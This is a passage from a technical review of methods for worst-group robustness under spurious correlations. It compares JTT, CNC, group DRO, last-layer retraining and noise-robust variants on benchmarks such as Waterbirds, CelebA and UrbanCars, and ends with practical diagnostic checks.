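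The lowest figure is close to the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues got by training until the network had memorized the training data. Average accuracy is 97.3% in both cases, so the training was probably similar. Liu and colleagues chose ERM's settings by worst-group validation accuracy and scored ten points higher, but they tried only three pairs of learning rate and weight decay.

Idrissi and colleagues searched much more widely. They drew 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size, trained each for 360 epochs, and kept the epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. Their best ERM setting used batches of four photographs, and its best epoch was 257 on average. Reaching that epoch took about 300,000 updates, compared with 22,500 for 300 epochs at Liu and colleagues' batch size.

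"Early stopping" is therefore a misleading name, because the network trained for a very long time and tuning used the validation labels to pick one good checkpoint out of 360. Small batches also make the updates noisier, which may have hindered memorization, although nobody tested that separately. When tuned without the validation labels, ERM lost 15.6 points on average. The same loss on Waterbirds would lower its score to about 70%, near the middle of the table.

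The effect is larger on CelebA, where ERM reached 79.7% in this study and 47.2% in Liu and colleagues'.

### Seven methods with the same search

Idrissi and colleagues tuned all seven methods with the same hyperparameter search. Four of the methods balance the data, either by sampling every class (or group) equally often or by deleting examples until the classes (or groups) are the same size. The table gives worst-group accuracy with standard deviations over five random seeds.

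| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| JTT | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
| Classes, equal sampling | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| Classes, deletion | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
| Groups, equal sampling | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
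| Groups, deletion | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

JTT matches ERM on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and does worse on CelebA. Its only clear gain is 6.5 points on CivilComments, where sampling the classes equally does just as well. JTT's reconstructed error set on CivilComments is nearly identical to the set of toxic comments, which suggests that upweighting it has much the same effect as balancing the classes.

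Class balancing doesn't remove the link between bird type and background. On Waterbirds, it raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 50%, but a rule based only on background would still be right 95% of the time. It does remove one of the two biases against a waterbird on land, the overall rarity of waterbirds, which raises their share among land photographs from 1.6% to 5%.

MultiNLI happens to show how noisy this study's results are. Its three classes are almost the same size, so deleting examples to balance them removes only 309 of the 206,175 sentence pairs. Training on the rest should be practically the same as ERM, yet it scored 2.7 points lower. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that deletion does badly because it can remove most of a rare group, but it removes too few examples here for that to explain the gap. The gap must come mainly from chance variation in the search, so a lead of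 two or three points on MultiNLI in this study is weak evidence for any method.

### What can be said for JTT

The equal budget of 50 draws favoured methods with fewer settings. ERM had 105 possible combinations on Waterbirds, so 50 draws could cover almost half of them. JTT also has a first-stage length and an upweight factor, which raise the number of combinations to 1,890, so 50 draws cover less than 3%. On average, only about 0.6 of the 50 draws would have the learning rate, weight decay and upweight factor that Liu and colleagues found best.

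The selected settings also look wrong for JTT. Idrissi and colleagues count six tuned hyperparameters for it, so both stages must share one learning rate, weight decay and batch size. The best JTT run on Waterbirds used a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay of 0.0001 and batches of four. With batches that small, even the shortest first stage in the search, 40 epochs, makes 48,000 updates. That is over ten times as many as Liu and colleagues' first model made, at 100 times the learning rate and with a ten-thousandth of the weight decay. A first model trained this way has probably memorized nearly all of Waterbirds. The second stage would then have few errors to upweight and be close to ordinary ERM, which would explain why the scores, 85.6% and 85.5%, are so similar.

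Something similar may have happened on MultiNLI. The replication trained BERT with AdamW, while Liu and colleagues used plain SGD to limit the first model. They reported 72.6%, five points higher than the replication's result.

JTT also depended less on finding the single best setting on Waterbirds. Its five best settings scored between 83.7% and 85.6%, while ERM's scored between 79.4% and 85.6%, so a smaller search would probably have lowered ERM's score more than JTT's.

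The replication is therefore strong evidence that well-tuned ERM can come within about a point of JTT's published Waterbirds score. It is weaker evidence of how well JTT works when its first model is properly restrained. But when computing time is fixed, JTT's larger search has to fit within it too, and class balancing needs no extra settings.

### Why group DRO wins on MultiNLI

Group DRO's 78.0% on MultiNLI is 8.4 points above the next best method. To explain the gap, Idrissi and colleagues point to the training signal that strict balancing loses and to group DRO's adjustable weights, which can penalize a mild cue without removing it completely.

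Lost training signal is a plausible explanation for the results with deletion, which leaves only 9,126 pairs, but it fits the results with equal sampling less well. They argue that equal sampling has a similar effect when training stops early, because the network has not yet trained on much of the large groups. But their best run with equal sampling lasted two epochs, which would have covered about 64% of the largest group by their own formula for the number of distinct examples drawn.

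*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* reports an experiment that helps separate the two explanations. It trains one network with ERM on 70% of the training data, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on the other 30%. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 67.0% with groups reweighted, 64.0% with the larger groups subsampled, and 78.0% with group DRO. All three used the same features, so the gap cannot come from losing data during feature learning. Group DRO's adjustable weights are the better explanation, since a group can remain the hardest even when it counts as much as the others.

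JTT's second stage also uses fixed weights, so even a much better error set would probably not bring JTT to 78%.

### Twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

*Change is Hard*, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, compares 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, including four medical ones. Its main table gives results for 17 of them without group labels, even for validation. JTT ranks tenth, with an average worst-group accuracy of 60.1%, compared with 59.9% for ERM and 66.2% for the best method. All nine methods ahead of JTT balance the classes in some way.

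JTT beat ERM on seven of the 12 datasets. Its largest gain was on the chest X-rays in CheXpert, where it reached 60.4% and ERM reached 41.7%, but resampling the classes reached 74.3%. On CelebA, JTT scored nine points below ERM, while resampling scored more than 16 points above ERM.

The benchmark sorts datasets by the kind of imbalance they contain. It measures the strength of a spurious correlation by how much the attribute *A* and the class *Y* reveal about each other:

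$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}$$

*I* is mutual information and *H* is entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread. The result is 0 if attribute and class are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The training counts give 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA and 0.04 for MultiNLI. Yang and colleagues therefore classify MultiNLI as having only attribute imbalance, and no method in their main table beats ERM on it by more than 0.4 points. JTT's success or failure on MultiNLI is thus poor evidence of whether it can handle a strong spurious correlation.

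They also warn against relying on worst-group accuracy alone. Across their models, higher worst-group accuracy went with lower worst-case precision. Precision for a class is the share of a model's answers for that class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across the classes. A CelebA classifier that answers "blond" more often will find more of the blond men, but more of its "blond" answers will be wrong. Precision is worth reporting beside any gain from JTT, because JTT's error sets strongly shift the class balance.

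### Retraining only the last layer

Yang and colleagues separately balanced the data used to train the representation and the data used to train the final classifier. On datasets dominated by spurious correlations, balancing the classifier's data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing the representation's data lowered it by 0.3. An ERM network apparently learns what the bird looks like but gives the background too much weight in its last layer.

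Deep feature reweighting (DFR) corrects only that layer:

1. Train a network with ERM.
2. Take examples with group labels, preferably ones the network has not trained on, and cut every group down to the size of the smallest.
3. Freeze the network up to its last layer and retrain that layer on the balanced set.

The Waterbirds validation set yields 133 photographs per group. CROIS, the method in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, differs mainly in the third step, where it uses group DRO and so doesn't need to discard examples. It trains on half of the validation labels and uses the other half to choose the final model.

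| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT (Liu and colleagues) | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| DFR | 91.0% | 90.4% | 68.5% | 69.6% |
| CROIS | 90.9% | 88.5% | 77.4% | 70.3% |

(The CROIS paper lists JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 88.1%, apparently a misprint for 81.1%.)

The DFR scores come from Yang and colleagues' benchmark, with group labels available. DFR scores lower than JTT on MultiNLI, where balancing barely improves the last layer. CROIS scores higher than JTT on all four datasets.

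DFR and CROIS train on group labels that JTT uses only for tuning. Comparing them with JTT is still fair for a practitioner, since all three methods need someone to label the same validation set. But the comparison doesn't fairly test whether JTT infers groups well, because DFR and CROIS retrain the last layer with true group labels and don't have to infer them.

A more serious objection is that the Waterbirds validation set contains more waterbirds on land than the training set does. The table below shows CROIS results that also avoid this problem, because both steps use training data and the validation set is used only to choose models. The first column gives the share of the training data set aside, with group labels, for the last layer.

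| Share used for retraining | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 69.8% | 44.4% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 90.3% | 75.3% | 68.7% |
| 30% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| 50% | 89.5% | 88.2% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Same data for both steps | 75.2% | 69.2% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

On Waterbirds, 30% of the training set includes only about 17 waterbirds on land, but that is enough to reach 89.6%. The last row shows how much the result depends on using examples the network hasn't already trained on. A network already classifies memorized photographs correctly, whatever their background, so training the last layer on them changes it little.

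Two methods from 2023 remove group labels from the retraining step. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) retrains the last layer on held-out examples and gives example *i* a weight proportional to

$$e^{-\gamma p_i}$$

where *p_i* is the probability that the ERM network assigns to the correct class and *γ* is a tuned constant. A further factor corrects for class size. With *γ* = 4, a waterbird on land that the network puts at 10% counts 30 times as much as a waterbird on water at 95%. Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) instead picks out held-out examples that the network misclassifies, or on which it disagrees with an early-stopped copy of itself, and adjusts the last layer on a class-balanced set of them.

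Like XRM, both apply JTT's idea to data the network has not seen, so the delicate restraint on JTT's first model becomes unnecessary.

Last-layer retraining also takes much less computation to tune. For two classes, the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 4,098 of the network's roughly 23.5 million parameters, and the frozen part processes each photograph only once. CROIS selects its ERM network by average validation accuracy and uses standard settings for its main results. JTT's full Waterbirds search takes as much computation as about 108 ERM runs.

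*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* reports a less favourable figure for DFR of 0.10 seconds per training step, compared with 0.07 for ERM and 0.09 for group DRO. Time per step is a poor guide here because trying another DFR setting requires rerunning only the short final stage.

### Problems with the benchmarks themselves

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun found that the best methods differ across the common benchmarks, and that some of these benchmarks do not meaningfully measure a method's performance. They advise practitioners to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

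The main table in *Change is Hard* shows the same disagreement. ERM ranks last of the 17 listed methods on Waterbirds and fourth on MultiNLI, while DFR ranks first on Waterbirds and ties for eleventh on MultiNLI. An average over such datasets depends heavily on which ones are included.

Waterbirds also contains wrong labels. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) report in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that three species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds. When they corrected the labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. That 3.5-point change is larger than the difference between many of the methods ranked on this dataset. Wrong labels could affect JTT in particular, because a network that has learned what landbirds look like will classify these birds as landbirds, and JTT will count them as errors and repeat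 them up to 100 times.

A standard test set can also be too easy. Jo and colleagues changed CelebA so that none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses and all of those in the test set did. Group DRO's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, although it had the true group labels. They did not test JTT or CNC on it, but both methods aim to approach group DRO's accuracy, and neither has any special protection against a change within a group.

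### Newer comparisons and larger models

Recent tables contain less new evidence about JTT and CNC than they appear to. The 2025 comparison by Jo and colleagues lists ERM at 62.6%, JTT at 83.8% and CNC at 88.5% on Waterbirds. These scores and the corresponding averages are identical to those Zhang and colleagues reported in 2022, so they are almost certainly copies. The comparison therefore still uses the low ERM baseline from the 2022 paper, three years after the replication that reached 85.5%.

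The November 2025 paper on embedding regularization likewise takes most of its JTT results from Yang and colleagues' benchmark, this time from the version with group labels. In those results, JTT scores 72.0% on Waterbirds and 69.1% on MultiNLI, compared with 69.1% and 66.8% for ERM.

Its one new experiment with JTT is more favourable to the method. In a two-class version of coloured digits, with colour matching the label for 80% of the training images, JTT reached 65.2% and ERM 30.9%. Group DRO reached 73.1%, close to the practical limit of about 75%, since a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. The two classes are almost equal in size, so class balancing cannot explain JTT's 34-point gain over ERM. This is some of the best evidence that JTT can correct for a spurious attribute itself, although the attribute here is artificial and very simple.

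The April 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tests group DRO and DFR, but not JTT or CNC, under much harsher conditions. Most of its datasets have only 800 training and 200 validation images. The spurious attribute is misleading for as few as 2% of a class's images, so the smallest groups have eight training images and two validation images.

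With two images, a group's validation accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The study concludes that having so few images makes tuning unreliable. This would be a serious problem for JTT, because all its settings depend on group validation accuracy. The most consistent method in the study was counterfactual knowledge distillation. It alters images until the network's prediction changes, has a human expert or a trusted model check whether the class really changed, and adds the images whose class stayed the same to the training data.

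The choice of pretrained network can also affect worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more varied image collections improved it consistently and significantly. Results for newer image architectures were mixed, and on text the basic BERT model was already competitive with the alternatives. LaBonte and colleagues (2024) found that larger pretrained models generally improve worst-group accuracy, but only with suitable class balancing. A method's gain over a ResNet-50 trained without class balancing may therefore shrink when the baseline is a larger, class-balanced network.

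Little evidence comes from current models. The November 2025 paper still uses ResNet-50 and BERT, and the 2026 reproducibility study trains a small ResNet-18 from random weights. The closest test is the 2026 SpurCon comparison on frozen pretrained representations, where a group-weighted linear classifier beat JTT on both medical datasets but not on Waterbirds.

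## Recognising when the inferred groups are wrong

Worst-group accuracy can be low after the second stage for several reasons, which the accuracy alone does not distinguish. The first model's errors may be mostly mislabelled examples, or they may reflect only one of several spurious attributes. The training data may contain no exceptions to the correlation. The first model may have learned the intended feature, so that its errors are hard examples. These failures need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

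### Mislabelled examples

JTT's error set also includes mislabelled photographs. If a photograph of a landbird on land is labelled "waterbird", it counts as an error whether the first model has learned to recognise the bird or the background.

The table shows the reconstructed Waterbirds error set after 10% of the labels are flipped at random, assuming the first model's predictions stay the same.

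| True group | Errors, clean labels | Errors, 10% flipped | Mislabelled among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 4 | 353 | 349 |
| Waterbird on water | 136 | 214 | 92 |
| Landbird on water | 69 | 74 | 12 |
| Waterbird on land | 49 | 45 | 1 |
| Total | 258 | 686 | 454 |

Two thirds of the errors are now mislabelled, and the correctly labelled minority photographs fall from 46% of the set to 15%. The upweight factor then does the damage. If a share *η* of the labels is wrong, the repeated mislabelled landbirds on land outnumber the correctly labelled ones once

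$$\lambda_{\text{up}} > \frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$$

That is a factor of 9 at 10% noise and 4 at 20%. The smallest factor Liu and colleagues tried on images was 20.

*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Lee et al., 2022) flipped labels in this way and found that JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 84.6% to 56.5% at 10% noise and to 6.0% at 20%. Its average accuracy at 20% noise was 13.5%, far worse than guessing, which suggests that the second model had learned the reversed labels. ERM lost less than six points of worst-group accuracy even at 30% noise.

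Their remedy, END, selects examples by the first model's uncertainty instead of its errors. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which depends on the predicted probabilities but not on the label. Suppose the model gives "landbird" 98% for a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird, and gives "waterbird" 30% for a correctly labelled waterbird on land. Selecting by loss favours the mislabelled landbird (3.9 against 1.2), whereas selecting by entropy favours the waterbird (0.61 against 0.10).

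This works only if the first model doesn't memorize the wrong labels or become overconfident about minority examples. When training that model, END therefore penalizes confident predictions, averages several versions of the network, and uses a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Up to 30% of the examples END selected on noisy Waterbirds came from minority groups.

A noise-resistant loss is not enough if the method still collects errors. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that when a model does not fit the wrong labels, its predictions differ from them, which puts those examples in the error set. SELF, the last-layer method that retrains on misclassified examples, makes this worse by keeping the errors with the highest loss, and it collapses on Waterbirds at 10%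 noise. RAD, which upweights errors as JTT does but trains only the last layer, degrades more slowly on Waterbirds. On CelebA, SELF does better than RAD, with a worst-group accuracy of 60% at 20% noise compared with zero for RAD.

Stromberg and colleagues clean the labels before running RAD, replacing each one with the majority label among the example's nearest neighbours in the network's representation. Their method, kNN-RAD, assumes that the representation separates the classes well, and their experiments used networks trained on clean labels.

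*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* tested kNN-RAD with noise in the whole training pipeline, and its advantage shrank. The paper's own method, POTER, avoids both errors and neighbours. It takes a reference set of minority-group photographs from the validation set and calculates the cheapest way to match the training photographs to reference photographs with the same label. The cost is the squared distance between pretrained representations. If *f_i* measures how much extra weight on photograph *i* would raise the total cost, its training weight is proportional to

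$$e^{-f_i/\tau}$$

where *τ* controls how uneven the weights are. A landbird mislabelled "waterbird" looks unlike the reference waterbirds, so it gets a low weight.

The table collects worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds from the three papers.

| Method | Source | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Oh and colleagues | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| JTT | Oh and colleagues | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
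| END | Oh and colleagues | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| SELF | Stromberg and colleagues | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| RAD | Stromberg and colleagues | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| kNN-RAD | Stromberg and colleagues | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| kNN-RAD | POTER paper | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | POTER paper | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| POTER | POTER paper | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

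Correct group labels would not solve the problem, since group DRO also chases high losses and drops by 38 points.

Label noise is harder to correct when it is confined to the minority groups. On Waterbirds, when the noise rate in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, kNN-RAD fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, while POTER still reached 78.3%. At 60%, most minority labels are wrong, so a vote among similar photographs can favour the wrong label. POTER relies instead on a validation set with clean class and group labels.

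### Telling rare examples from mislabelled ones

A network learns both rare and mislabelled examples late, so the time it takes to learn them does not separate the two. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, measure how quickly the network forgets them:

1. Split the training data into two random halves.
2. Train on the first half until the network classifies all of it correctly.
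3. Continue training on the second half only.
4. For each example in the first half, record the epoch after which the network always gets it wrong.

The network forgets mislabelled examples quickly because the second half contains many similar examples with the right label. It forgets rare ones slowly because little in the second half resembles them. Maini and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ranking the images by forgetting time placed a mislabelled image ahead of a correctly labelled one in 94% of pairs, compared with 74% for learning time.

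Minority groups created by a spurious correlation are hard for this test because they resemble the majority of the *wrong* class. Half of Waterbirds would contain about 1,750 landbirds on land. If the network relies on the background, those photographs push its prediction for a waterbird on land towards "landbird", just as they do for a mislabelled landbird. Maini and colleagues saw this in a network trained to tell horses from aeroplanes. Horses against blue backgrounds and planes against green ones were among the first images it forgot.

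The examples forgotten quickly are therefore a good shortlist for a person to inspect, but deleting them automatically could remove the examples that JTT needs. The result also depends on the learning rate in the second half, because the network may forget nothing if the rate is very low.

### Several spurious attributes

An error set can be accurate for one spurious attribute and still leave the model relying on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image also has an urban or rural background and an object such as a fireplug or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other, so neither matches it in only 0.25%.

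The table shows average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, and how far accuracy falls below it in each kind of group.

| Method | Average | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| JTT, first model trained for 1 epoch | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, first model trained for 2 epochs | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
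| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

After one epoch, the first model's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were just over 70%. JTT's correction changed accordingly. It reduced the background gap and widened the object gap with the one-epoch model, and did the opposite with the two-epoch model.

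If the first model follows the background perfectly, its errors are the 5% of images with a misleading background, and repeating them 19 times makes the background uninformative. The object still matches the car in 95% of the images, both among the errors and among the rest, so the second model can rely on it instead. CNC has the same problem. Two cars of the same class on different backgrounds appear with the same kind of object about 90% of the time, so the network can pull their representations together by recognising the object.

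Worst-group accuracy can rise even when a method narrows the gap for one attribute but widens it for another. In the one-epoch case, it rose from about 28% to 56% because accuracy improved greatly on the group where both attributes mislead, even though the object gap widened.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives the condition for this in a simple linear model. Each feature that is right with probability *p* contributes a strength *s* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With *s_c* for the intended feature, an image's margin is

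$$M = s_c + \sum_{\text{attributes that agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{attributes that mislead}} s_j$$

The sums cover only the attributes that training has not yet neutralized, and the model is right when the margin *M* is positive. Suppose the intended feature is right 90% of the time (*s_c* = 2.2) and two attributes, the background and the object, are each right 95% of the time (2.9 each). An image where only the background misleads has a margin of 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2. After training neutralizes the object, the margin falls to 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, and the model gets the image wrong because the object no longer offsets the background. In the worst case, where both attributes mislead, the margin rises from −3.7 to −0.7, but the model is still wrong.

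Alavi also saw the effect in bird photographs with two spurious attributes, the background and a watermark. Training on images with swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. A new run of JTT on UrbanCars reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 20.0% for ERM, but the object gap widened to 16.4 points.

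With more spurious attributes, there are also fewer examples to find in which none of them matches the label. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) object to group reweighting partly for this reason in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Alavi's test had four attributes, each matching the label 95% of the time, so the expected number of images in which none matched was 0.05 out of 8,000. JTT's worst-group accuracy in that test was 0.2%.

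The remedies that work best require someone to name the attributes. Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble swaps backgrounds and objects between classes and trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit. Another classifier sets each layer's weight for a new image. Alavi's PEEL also trains on edited images and reached 94.1% on UrbanCars with exact edits. A variant that proposed its own edits and made them with an image generator reached 72.0%, about the same as JTT.

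### Correlations without exceptions

If every waterbird in the training data is on water and every landbird is on land, JTT has no useful examples to repeat. The first model may still misclassify some images, but they all have the usual background, so no upweight factor weakens the correlation. CNC can still form pairs from the predictions, but both images in a positive pair have the same background. Validation data from the same source may have the same defect, as Bender and colleagues warn, in which case the minority groups are empty there too and nobody can calculate their accuracy.

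Exceptions alone do not settle which feature is the spurious one. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show this with images that have a shape and a colour, each of which takes two values, and two equally common labels. The training data look like this:

| Features that match the label | Share of data |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

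Two different processes produce these figures:

- **Shape is the stable feature.** It matches the label 75% of the time everywhere. Colour matches 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other, or 85% overall.
- **Colour is the stable feature.** It matches the label 85% of the time everywhere. Shape matches 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other, or 75% overall.

In either case, shape and colour both match with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75%, and the other rows agree as well. Once the two halves are mixed, no algorithm can use inputs and labels alone to determine which process produced the data, however much data it has. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any such mixed data, another process with different stable features could have produced the same distribution.

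They tested this on coloured digits, in a test set where the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL, which splits data to violate an invariance condition, reached 67.2% accuracy when shape was the stable feature and 17.8% when colour was. LfF had the opposite bias, with 21.2% when shape was stable and 74.2% when colour was. Invariant risk minimization, which was given the half each image came from, reached 66.4% and 84.7% respectively.

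JTT and CNC avoid the result by assuming that the first model relies mainly on the spurious feature. If the first model learns colour in this example, its errors are the 15% of images whose colour does not match the label. Repeating those images about 5.7 times makes colour useless for prediction, while shape stays 75% reliable. This is the right correction if shape is the stable feature, but if colour is stable, it trains the second model to ignore the feature it should use.

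Validation group labels add information that the theorem excludes, because a person has decided which attribute should not matter. But JTT and CNC use these labels only to choose between models, so the labels help only if at least one of those models has learned the intended feature.

Lin and colleagues propose using extra information, such as when or where each example was collected, to divide the data into parts where the spurious correlation differs. If no part contains exceptions to the correlation, someone has to collect or create them. Edited images need checking, because an edit can change the bird as well as the background. In Alavi's two-attribute bird data, swapping only the backgrounds gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.4%. This fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edits replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the label.

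### When the intended feature is easier to learn

The first model can also fail by learning the intended feature too well. *Complexity Matters* (2024) notes that JTT needs a point in training where the model follows the spurious feature more than the intended one, which happens when the spurious feature is much easier to learn. On two harder artificial datasets, upweighting the best inferred group from any epoch gave worst-group accuracies of only 42% and 53%.

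In a hypothetical set of 10,000 photographs, divided equally between two classes, the background matches the label in 90% of cases. A random tenth of the photographs are too blurred for the animal to be recognised. One possible first model uses only the background. Another recognises every clear animal and guesses at random on the blurred ones. In the table, each model's errors are repeated nine times.

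| | Learned the background | Learned the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 500 |
| Minority share of errors | 100% | 10% |
| Enrichment of minority groups | 10 | 1 |
| Background matches label after repetition | 50% | 90% |
| Blurred share after repetition | 10% | 36% |

If JTT upweights the second model's errors, the background still predicts the label as well as it did before. Blurred photographs then make up over a third of the training data, and the background is the only useful cue in them, so JTT could make the final model rely on it more. CNC would do no better, because a correctly classified photograph and a misclassified one from the same class would have different backgrounds 18% of the time, the same as a random pair.

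If the model instead uses the background when the animal is blurred, it makes only 100 errors, all on minority photographs. The order in which a network learns two features therefore matters less than which one it uses on the photographs it misclassifies.

Amplifying the first model's bias does not solve this. BAM, from Li and colleagues, amplifies it by giving each training example its own adjustable vector, which strengthens the preference for whatever is easiest to learn. If that is the animal, hard photographs make up even more of the errors. MultiNLI is a real case where the errors mostly mark difficulty, with about 96% of the pairs in the error set containing no negation word. A predictor trained on a few attribute labels, as in SSA or PG-DRO, is a better choice here because it does not depend on what the first model learned most easily.

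### Checks with a few dozen labelled examples

1. **Check the class labels of 30 random errors.** In the example with 10% noise, about 20 would be wrong. If all 30 are right, the mislabelled share of the error set is below 10% with 95% confidence. If several are wrong, clean the labels or select by uncertainty before trying a larger upweight factor.

2. **Label the attribute on the same 30 errors.** About 14 of JTT's Waterbirds errors would be minority photographs, compared with one or two in a random sample. Five or more would be unlikely by chance (under 2%). Make the comparison within each class, because errors also track the rare class. Thirty may be too few where the signal is weaker: men make up about 11% of the blond people in JTT's CelebA error set and 6% of all blond people, a difference of one or two photographs.

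3. **If minority examples are scarce among the errors, edit about 30 photographs.** Replace the background and see how much the first model's score for each class changes, using a harmless edit such as a slight crop for comparison. A large change means that the model relies on the background but the data contain few exceptions. A small one means that it learned something else. Counting changed predictions is less sensitive than measuring scores. With eight redundant attributes, Alavi found that the count detected nothing in three of five runs, while the scores revealed all eight attributes.

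4. **Repeat the edits on the second model for every attribute you can name.** If it still responds to one of them, that attribute can still mislead it. Then compare the two models on the same labelled photographs where only that attribute misleads, and count how many went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. A few dozen photographs will show a large shift, but not the two-point widening that JTT caused on UrbanCars. With 25 photographs and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is seven points.
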